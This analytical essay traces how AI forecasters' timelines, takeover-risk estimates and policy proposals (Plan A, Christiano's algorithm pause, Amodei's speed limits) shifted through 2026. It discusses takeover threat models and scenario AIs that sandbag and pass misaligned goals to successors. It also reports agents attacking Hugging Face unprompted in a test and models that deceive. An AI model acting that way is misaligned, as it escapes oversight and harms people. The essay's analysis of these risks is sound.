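Between January 2025 and June 2026, the middle of his range moved from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, a delay of about two months for every three that passed. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved much more during 2025, and all his statements are consistent with 2027. The ranges are also loose interpretations of phrases like "as little as", which give the earliest plausible date but not a median.

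Amodei indicated his confidence most clearly in the January essay, where he assumed "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one or two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described this as a strong belief that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, which drops his distinction between the two periods.

He gave two reasons for expecting it soon. AI had improved smoothly for a decade as companies added computing power and training tasks, and if that continued, it could not take "more than a few years" for AI to surpass humans at essentially everything. AI was also writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought this feedback loop might lead to AI building its successor without human help in one or two years. His argument resembles the AI Futures Project's, but he did not estimate how much effective compute or research taste the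 last steps would require, and he wrote that the timing "deserves an essay of its own".

In June, Amodei relied mainly on the first reason in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By September, the feedback loop had become central to his argument. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that AI would have a narrower capability within 6 to 12 months, when a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Amodei's dates had been among the earliest, but according to a video headline on CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress.

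Amodei's latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In January he estimated that AI was perhaps one or two years from building its own successor, so the limits would apply to something he expects soon. They would also make his forecast harder to judge, just as the AI Futures Project's dates are harder to judge because they assume no slowdown.

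### Altman and OpenAI

In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" but might take longer (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two thousand days would end in March 2030, three thousand in December 2032 and four thousand in September 2035. OpenAI had written in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. Three thousand days would end only about five months before that ten-year period, though Lockwood describes Altman's estimate as a shortened one.

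Altman's next statements were about AGI, an easier milestone. In his January 2025 essay "Reflections", he wrote that he was "now confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense. He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and said OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. The essay gave no date for AGI (VentureBeat, 2025). Two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, Altman told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025).

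It is hard to tell exactly what Altman meant by AGI. TIME gave OpenAI's historical definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat, reporting on the same essay, quoted another of the company's definitions, AI systems "generally smarter than humans". An AI that excelled at tests could meet the second definition and still be unable to do most jobs. Later in 2025, he called AGI "not a super-useful term".

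In 2026 Altman went back to using the term "AGI". 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, reports that in a podcast that July he called AGI "very near" and thought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was already close to the threshold. In August he told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, quoted in Lockwood). In the same interview, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated that the company was "80% of the way" there.

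This prediction has a deadline, but outsiders could not test it because the system would be internal and the condition is that Altman himself would call it AGI. The "80% of the way" claim is no easier to check, because nobody has defined how to measure the distance.

Around the same time, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman told the interviewer David Senra that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly. Three years later he thought he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. As an example, he said he still clicked through his email and copied and pasted text by hand, although he could have used Codex, OpenAI's agent. An AI that could outperform people at most valuable work might therefore exist for some time before it did most of that work. This makes it easier to believe both that AGI is very near and that the economy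 will look much the same when it arrives, but it also means that AGI in Altman's sense could arrive with less immediate effect than the term suggests to an ordinary reader.

In late 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called these "internal goals" and warned that the dates "may be quite wrong". In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal and kept the March 2028 date for the second.

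OpenAI has kept its goal of March 2028 during a year in which most forecasters moved their dates at least once. The goal may not match what OpenAI expects, because managers may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or a cautious one to avoid embarrassment. Greenblatt could not tell how confident OpenAI was in this one. The automated researcher sounds similar to a SAR, which the AI Futures Project now expects in 2027. If the two milestones are comparable, the project's forecast is earlier than OpenAI's own target.

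### Hassabis and Musk

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI later than Amodei did. Lockwood reports that Hassabis predicted it would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. The collection lists this prediction under 2024, but the news article it cites gave a range of five to ten years, which matches 2030–2035 only when counted from 2025. The article described the milestone as AI that can match humans at any task. This demanding definition may account for part of the gap between Hassabis and Altman. It explains less of the gap with Amodei, whose milestone is also very demanding but who expected it at least three years earlier.

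Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than humans within two years. The head of the Chinese company Baidu thought AGI was more than ten years away. By the end of Musk's two years in 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, which very few people could hope to do, but Patel still could not get it to edit his videos. Musk's prediction had therefore come true for parts of mathematics, but not for every task.

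### Greenblatt's test of the early-2027 prediction

Anthropic's March 2025 prediction had a clearer date than most, but it still lacked a test. Greenblatt supplied one in late 2025. He listed three things that AI matching Amodei's description should be able to automate:

- all or virtually all AI research and development, at a pace at least comparable to that of human researchers;
- the remote work of scientific research at any one company, in most relevant fields;
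- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to do perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the US.

He would count the prediction as wrong if AI obviously could not do any of this by the start of July 2027. The first item should be the easiest to judge, at least for employees of AI companies. He thought Anthropic was giving the prediction a probability of about 50%, while he gave it about 6%.

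Greenblatt worked out what should happen before July 2027 if Anthropic was right, because waiting until then would leave little time to act. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which something like powerful AI exists in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario had it in June 2025. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, the scenario's remaining 27 months had to fit into 17 real months, so he shortened every step accordingly.

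| Due | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research |
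| March 2027 | – | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

Anthropic never endorsed these steps. Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress, but a sudden breakthrough could produce the same result in another way.

He expected actual progress to be three or four times slower, so December 2026 would look like the March 2026 row. METR's long-run trend was consistent with this, with a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026. He also doubted that powerful AI would follow automated engineering within a few months, because automation often stalls on the last few skills. He thought the gap could be one to four years.

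In late 2026 the speed-up looks roughly on Anthropic's schedule. April's staff survey gave an average coding speed-up of 4, which was ahead of the table, but self-reports have been unreliable. METR's assessment is a better check. The AI Futures Project used METR's October figures to derive a speed-up of about 70% in overall AI progress, the effect Greenblatt had estimated would come from making engineers ten times as fast. By his conversion, Anthropic's engineers were then working about twice as fast as the September row requires. He had given this around a 15% chance of happening by the end of the year. The conversion is rough, and some of the gain may have come from AI's help with research ideas rather than engineering. However, a comparison with *AI 2027* gives a similar answer. The scenario has a speed-up of this size in about March 2027, which Greenblatt's compressed schedule moves to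 November 2026.

AI's ability to work alone is further behind. Greenblatt guessed that time horizons on real engineering work inside AI companies were about half as long as on METR's tasks. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would then become about six hours on that work, which nearly meets the March requirement of a day. Reaching two weeks by June would have taken almost four more doublings in a few months. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work suggests that halving METR's figures may still overstate these time horizons.

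In Greenblatt's trials, AI agents did much better on software projects that were easy to check, but his schedule requires them to succeed at engineering tasks picked at random within the company, many of which are harder to check.

The step predicted for this December, virtually full automation of engineering, very likely will not happen on time. In the figures Patel cited, Claude "leads" just over a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and even Aschenbrenner does not expect it to fully automate half before June 2027. Both figures include research, so engineering alone may be further along, but probably not far enough.

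Greenblatt's own forecast was also too slow. Models reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours in April, eight months earlier than the trend he relied on had projected. He expected AI companies to have about $100 billion in annualised revenue by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that by July 2026. His 6% now looks too low. But Anthropic's prediction still seems more likely to fail than to succeed, because even the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which is six months after Greenblatt's deadline.

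### Commercial interest

One objection to all these dates is that the people giving them benefit if investors believe them. TechSpot noted that Altman wrote of superintelligence in "a few thousand days" while OpenAI was seeking $6–6.5 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar point about Amodei in September 2026. Anthropic was preparing to go public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world economy. A market that large is plausible only if AI can do much of the world's work, so an early date for powerful AI supports the company's valuation.

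The motive is real, but only predictions whose deadlines have passed can show how far the dates are wrong. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Greenblatt judged that the first prediction had not come true by its deadline. In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, Axios reported that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei had not said whose code he meant, and the figure was presumably much lower across the software industry. In June, three months after the second deadline, he wrote that AI was writing "most" of the code at major AI companies, which is less than essentially all.

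Those misses fit Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that their "six months" should be read as 6 to 18 months. Errors in this direction are to be expected from people with a commercial interest in AI. But superforecasters and the public, who had no such interest, made larger errors in the other direction, so trusting either group instead of the leaders would have given worse forecasts.

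The dates also vary too much for commercial interest alone to explain them. Hassabis runs a competing lab and put AGI in the 2030s. Kokotajlo had a median of 2027 throughout 2024, and he had left OpenAI by the time Altman wrote of a few thousand days. Expecting powerful AI soon may also lead people to start or join AI companies.

Self-interest may have more influence on wording and on the choice of milestone. Anthropic's blog post used more confident wording than the document it summarised. The share of code that AI writes sounds more impressive than the gain in speed. In 2025, when Claude was already writing much of Anthropic's code, staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. Altman can choose his own definition of AGI. These choices need not be dishonest, because a sincere optimist can pick the most flattering reading of a vague term.

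Todd's scoring mostly covers benchmarks, revenue and other things that happened within 18 months. He suggests allowing up to three times the original wait, which for Anthropic's forecast would mean powerful AI arriving between late 2026 and early 2031. That range includes most of the forecasters' medians, but nobody has tested whether errors in six-month forecasts grow proportionally in forecasts of several years. The predictions that matter most to investors, powerful AI by early 2027 and an automated researcher by March 2028, have not reached their deadlines.

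## What forecasters said about catastrophe as their dates moved

Kokotajlo, Christiano, Amodei and Aschenbrenner all gave early dates and warned about what superintelligence might do. Their estimates of the risk are harder to track than their dates, because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods and rest on different assumptions about how careful developers will be. Some of the warnings include no number.

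| | Date forecast at the time | Stated risk | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | AGI: median of 2027 | 70% that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | – |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superintelligence in late 2027 in the scenario; AGI medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) | In words: one ending in which AI kills almost everyone | None |
| AI Futures Project, late 2025 | AGI medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo) and 2035 (Lifland) | In words: core concerns unchanged | – |
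| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Superintelligence in 2030 in the new scenario, if governments do not act | In words | An international deal to delay superintelligence to 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) probably in 2027 | In words | An industry-wide pause, then an international agreement |
| Christiano, 2023 | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, for AI that could build a Dyson sphere | 22% for an AI takeover | – |
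| Christiano, November 2026 | One chance in three of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About 10% for a takeover within a year; about 50% within three years at full speed | Stop improving algorithms until the labs are secure |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Regulation without a slowdown |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Powerful AI in mid-2027 to mid-2028 (his June estimate) | In words: "very small" with the right choices | Legal limits on the pace of development, but no pause |
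| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Superintelligence in 2028, or 2028–29 | In words: a solvable problem that could easily go wrong | Tight security and an American lead |
| Aschenbrenner, November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2028 | – | – |

### Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo's 70% estimate, which he gave in an interview with the New York Times, covers catastrophic harm as well as extinction. He gave it before the AI Futures Project made any of its revisions, so it cannot show whether the move to later dates in 2025 made him more hopeful.

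Lifland's figure is older still. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists it as 35% in March 2023, when he expected AGI in the late 2030s or later. The list's estimates range from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. All of these people took the danger seriously, so a person's concern about AI is a poor guide to their estimate.

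In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues described a catastrophe without saying how likely it was. Humans keep control in one of the scenario's two endings.

Late in 2025, after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, the group maintained that its core concerns still stood. How its members spent their time supports this. In July 2026 they published their next big scenario, a plan to slow AI down, and said it had taken up most of the past year. They were therefore working on it while their own forecasts were moving later.

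In November 2026 the dates moved back to 2027. In the summary of that update, Lifland and colleagues give probabilities for the milestones but describe the danger in words, writing that companies are "not on track to align a SAR" and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in "an extremely bad position". The concern is the same as in the 2025 scenario, where Agent-4 has goals its makers did not intend. They do not say in the update whether Kokotajlo would now give a number above or below 70%.

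### Christiano's probabilities in 2023 and 2026

Christiano is the only one of the four who gave detailed probabilities both before and after a large change in his dates. In 2023 he answered several versions of the question "how likely is a really bad outcome?", and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* shows how the answers fit together:

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
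|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build, 7% by AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | The 22% and the 9% above, plus 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

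These estimates took into account people's efforts to prevent the outcomes. Christiano asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% on one day and 66% on another.

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto and an interview to Patel. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would be running things and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano told Patel that the chance of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. In Toronto he said that if development continued as fast as possible, the chance of a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip".

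Much of the coverage left out some of these conditions. Mowshowitz summarises the coin flip as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead, but omits the three-year limit. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", makes a stronger claim than Christiano's numbers support. Christiano gave even odds of a takeover only if development went ahead at full speed, and thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would then die. In 2023 he had expected most humans to die in roughly half of takeovers. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports the two figures separately and explains that the larger one depends on what the labs do.

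Christiano's 10% covers only the coming year, while the 22% chance of takeover he gave in 2023 had no deadline. In 2023 he also gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030. If early and late arrival were equally dangerous, those figures imply roughly a 3% chance of a takeover by 2030 (0.15 × 0.22). His new figure is about three times that, for a single year. His shift to earlier dates can explain most of the increase.

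They may not explain all of it. In replies to readers in 2023, Christiano guessed that the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one, though he warned that this condition was hard to define. His 2026 figure for full-speed development is also about 50%, but it has a three-year deadline. AI capable of taking over would have to arrive within those three years, so he must put the chance of a takeover once it arrives at 50% or more, and higher if he doubts it will arrive in time. Full speed also seems a milder condition than no effort at all. His estimate of the danger from careless development has therefore probably risen somewhat, although the difference could be noise in numbers this rough.

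His statements about controlling AI have also become more pessimistic. In 2023 he had "very little idea" how real a problem takeover would be, and was somewhat optimistic that companies could deal with it simply because they wanted to make a good product. By November 2026 he thought it quite likely that people would lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. According to Patel's summary, he expects fixes for cheating during training and better automated graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will solve the remaining problems during the explosion.

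Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had found that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Both are evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but not much evidence of how hard it is to control.

### Amodei and Aschenbrenner

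At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). His answer was vaguer than the question, since things could go really badly without AI destroying humanity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted the figure a year later alongside extinction estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, and up to 20% from Musk.

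In his January 2026 essay, Amodei warned against "doomerism" and called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. He wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. Axios reported that he also warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilisation unless people acted quickly and wisely.

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small."

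This describes what could happen if companies and governments behave well. He doesn't say how likely that is, so it is not a reduction from 25%. Risk can still be estimated when it depends on choices. Christiano handles this by giving one number for full-speed development and another that allows for some restraint.

Aschenbrenner has described the danger without giving a probability. In *Situational Awareness* he wrote that controlling AI much smarter than people was an unsolved but solvable technical problem. He thought things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion and that failure could be catastrophic. He wanted American labs to guard their secrets and build a lead over China, partly so that they could give up some of that lead to work on safety.

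His November 2026 letter was written for investors, and the forecasts that reached the press are mostly about money. Dina reports that he expects most of today's companies to lose their value on the way to superintelligence. When he promises in the letter "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", he means risk to his fund, which nearly collapsed in July. These statements don't show whether he still thinks alignment is solvable. If he does hold his 2024 view, its warning applies directly to the takeoff he now forecasts. Either way, his date for superintelligence has barely changed since 2024, so his case can't show whether a forecaster's fears change with the date.

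### Plan A

The forecasters' recommendations changed much more clearly than their risk estimates. The AI Futures Project recommended nothing in *AI 2027*, but in July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction" and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

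Kokotajlo argues for delaying superintelligence because, as he says in Axios' *First look*, delay would give society "more time to solve the various problems that it represents". Thomas Larsen, his co-author, wants the last stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Both worry about more than controlling AI. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo argued that the extra time would also help to spread AI's benefits and keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

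*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of the same interview, sets out how the deal would work. Both countries would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so that AI kept improving at closer to its historical pace. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers could stay private. The deal would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that no single project could build an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, the computing power added since it began would be destroyed, for example by kill switches that the rival country controlled, so that neither side could use it to win a renewed race.

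Open research would make violations easier for outsiders to spot, and safety researchers everywhere could study the methods. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. The plan is politically difficult because it needs two rival governments to accept each other's inspections and kill switches. Kokotajlo accepted that his audience would probably not listen, but thought it was still worth recommending what would actually be good.

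Four months later the group's goal was much the same, but it had less time. Lifland and colleagues write that if a SAR is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Ideally the whole industry would pause first and an international agreement would follow. This order suits the earlier date because a handful of companies could in principle stop within weeks, while a verified treaty between the United States and China would probably take much longer.

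### Christiano's pause on algorithms

Christiano makes a narrower proposal that AI developers stop improving their methods for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and for reinforcement learning, until they can keep those methods secret. According to Constantin, Christiano estimates that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

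Christiano, who sits on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued that better security now would keep open the option of slowing down later. If a lab's models start to misbehave halfway through an intelligence explosion, the lab ought to slow down, but if China has stolen the models or the methods, slowing down may only hand China the lead. He admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

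Plan A and Christiano's pause seem to give opposite advice about secrecy. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their training methods, while Christiano wants them to stop inventing new ones until they can hide them. They differ mostly because Plan A assumes a deal that lets each country check that the other is not racing, which makes knowing a rival's methods less dangerous. Without a deal, a country could immediately use a stolen method to race. The AI Futures Project shares Christiano's worry about theft, and its November update warns that China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR and perhaps the model itself.

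### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In September 2026, Amodei changed his recommendation about pausing AI development. He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can act on their own, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have such behaviour to study. Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

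Two developments had convinced him. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked during a test in July. The first concerns timing, but the attack is evidence about how AI behaves and would matter whatever date he expected. His forecast for powerful AI had moved about a year later since early 2025, so an earlier official date cannot explain why he began to call for a slowdown.

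The September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress, and those countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The November essay proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, limit recursive self-improvement, and control the overall pace at the frontier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

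Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had separately delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

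In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he needs to stop the car.

If six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, far short of the year or two that Amodei said would be valuable. The law he proposes would require waits of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and six of those would add 12 to 18 months. These are upper limits, because a company could keep doing research with its previous model during each wait. Anthropic's voluntary rule is therefore mostly a demonstration, and nearly all the useful delay would depend on Congress.

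Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are large, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that last claim. The AI Futures Project agrees that time spent on alignment would reduce the risk, but it does not think the companies are on track to succeed at their current pace. It would let other countries catch up as part of a deal, while Amodei wants to keep America's lead and use some of it to slow down.

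## Which premises the catastrophe conclusions depended on

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again, but described the danger in much the same words throughout. To see whether that is consistent, it helps to write the total risk as a sum over years:

total risk = Σ P(superintelligence arrives in year *t*) × P(catastrophe if it arrives in year *t*)

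A timeline forecast estimates when superintelligence will arrive. The total probability of catastrophe also depends on the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence does arrive. Changing the forecast date therefore changes the total only if the conditional risk differs between the earlier and later years, or if the new forecast gives a higher probability that superintelligence never arrives.

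### Two dates and two kinds of risk

All the numbers in this example are invented. One forecaster's median for superintelligence is 2027 and another's is 2034. The last two columns show two possible assumptions about the conditional risk, either that it is always 50% or that it falls as people get longer to prepare.

| Arrival | Forecast with median 2027 | Forecast with median 2034 | Constant conditional risk | Falling conditional risk |
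|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2028–2030 | 20% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| 2031–2034 | 8% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 2035–2050 | 12% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After 2050 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Never | 5% | 10% | – | – |

Multiplying each arrival probability by its conditional risk and adding up the results gives:

| | Median 2027 | Median 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: risk from superintelligence that arrives by 2030 | 35% | 10% |
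| Constant: eventual risk | 47.5% | 45% |
| Falling: risk from superintelligence that arrives by 2030 | 33% | 8.5% |
| Falling: eventual risk | 38% | 24.5% |

If the conditional risk is always 50%, moving the median from 2027 to 2034 lowers the eventual risk by only 2.5 percentage points, because the later forecast gives a higher chance that superintelligence never arrives. But the risk from superintelligence that arrives by 2030 drops from 35% to 10%. If preparation lowers the conditional risk, the eventual risk falls by about a third.

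Kokotajlo and Amodei both argue that extra time would make AI safer, so their views are closer to the version in which the risk falls with later dates. By that reasoning, Kokotajlo's move to later dates in 2025 should have lowered his estimate of the eventual risk. The reduction could be small, though, because some years are more useful than others. If progress is merely slow, researchers get extra years with weak models, and Amodei thinks extra time with such models in 2023 would have taught them little. Plan A would give them extra years near the end, with models that resemble the dangerous ones. The conditional risk may therefore depend more on how long the last stretch of development takes than on the calendar year.

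### Likely eventually, likely soon, or urgent

Forecasters who worry about AI often conclude that catastrophe is likely eventually, that it is likely soon, and that drastic action is needed now. Revising the forecast date of superintelligence affects each conclusion differently.

The belief that catastrophe is likely eventually depends almost entirely on the conditional risk, meaning the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is built. The belief that it is likely soon also depends on an early date, so it should have changed whenever proponents revised their dates. Christiano's did change, and he told Patel that the world had moved from "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" to a severe one within 6 to 12 months. He estimated a takeover risk of significantly more than 10% for the coming year at full speed, and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that year. Dividing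 the first by the second gives a conditional risk well above 30%, even counting only takeovers within that year.

Kokotajlo's near-term forecast is also conditional. He thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially. When Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, he replied that he did not think everyone would probably be dead that soon.

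Whether drastic action is needed now also depends on how long the action takes, how much harm it does if it comes too early, and whether a clear warning will come first. Suppose a treaty could not take effect until the end of 2030. In the invented example, the probability that superintelligence would already exist by then is 70% under the early forecast and 20% under the late one. If the risk of catastrophe given superintelligence stays at 50%, even the late forecast implies a 10% chance of a catastrophe that the treaty would come too late to prevent. That is ample reason to start negotiating, but a weaker reason to stop all frontier development this year, because a pause a few years later would probably still come in time.

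Erdil, who expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does, thinks it is too early to pause, but the two agreed that the world needs a workable plan for superintelligence. Patel adds that anyone who thinks such a plan will require a global treaty should want to stop antagonising China. Christiano doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong, which is a reason to act before there is clear evidence of trouble.

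### What happened to the premises

The belief that an AI catastrophe is likely at some point depends on three main premises, none of which includes a date: that AI trained with current methods will have goals its makers did not intend, that it will improve too fast for people to correct those goals, and that competition will keep developers from stopping.

The AI Futures Project had numerical models of timelines and takeoff, but it never had a model of misalignment that it could revise. When the AXRP interviewer asked how the team had decided that the AI in *AI 2027* would be misaligned, Lifland said this was probably "the median view of our team going in". He added that it was "kind of hard to change your view" and that he was "generally confused" about the chance of alignment going well. The team had listed the goals an AI might end up with and picked one for the story, in which the AI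 comes to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

For the group's next scenario, Lifland worked on a very simple model of alignment. The chance of success depended on how much computing power a company devoted to alignment, relative to what it would use for full-speed development, and on how well its leaders made decisions. He thought forecasters also needed a more basic account of which goals a training process could produce and how strongly training and testing select among them. Without that account, an alignment experiment could not change the group's forecast in the way that a new time horizon from METR could change its dates.

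The group did revise its premise about takeoff speed. Its December 2025 model gave a lower probability to a takeoff of a few months, and the August 2026 version forecast a slightly slower takeoff still. METR's November finding of no obvious bottleneck, however, was evidence for a faster one. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with about a 20% chance of ten years or more. In *AI 2027*, people have only a few months between the first signs that Agent-4 has its own goals and the point of no return, which Lifland places in late 2027. If takeoff lasted ten years, they would have far more chances to notice a problem and fix it. Lifland said slower takeoffs "feel less pressing because we can do stuff about them later", which suggests that he thinks they are less dangerous.

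Even so, slower takeoffs might not lower the overall risk much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of takeoffs shorter than a year end in catastrophe and 40% of longer ones do. If the chance of a short takeoff falls from 50% to 30%, the risk of catastrophe given a takeoff falls only from 55% to 49%. The group said its core concerns still stood, which is consistent with a drop of that size or a much larger one.

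Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, questioned another part of the scenario, arguing that if people find it hard to give an AI the goals they want, an AI should also find it hard to give its successor the right goals. Lifland agreed that the two problems were probably related, but said that passing on existing goals may be easier than instilling different ones. In the story, Agent-4 also gains time by deliberately working below its full ability, and Lifland estimated that it puts at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers would.

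In the scenario, one American company is clearly ahead, but the real leading companies turned out to be close together. Lifland said the group could probably have foreseen this if it had guessed that computing power would be spread among several companies. He thought a close race could make things worse, because companies that distrust each other would race each other as well as China. It could also make power less concentrated and give the AIs a wider variety of goals.

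While writing *AI 2027*, the authors tried to find a realistic story in which solving alignment takes much longer than two or three months and humanity still succeeds, but they could not make the politics believable. Plan A instead assumes that the US government acts as they hope.

The authors were also less sure of extinction than the scenario's darker ending suggests. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. An AI that controlled the world could keep people alive using few of its resources, and might do so if it cared about them even slightly. The authors therefore count a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

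### Yudkowsky and Soares: an argument without a date

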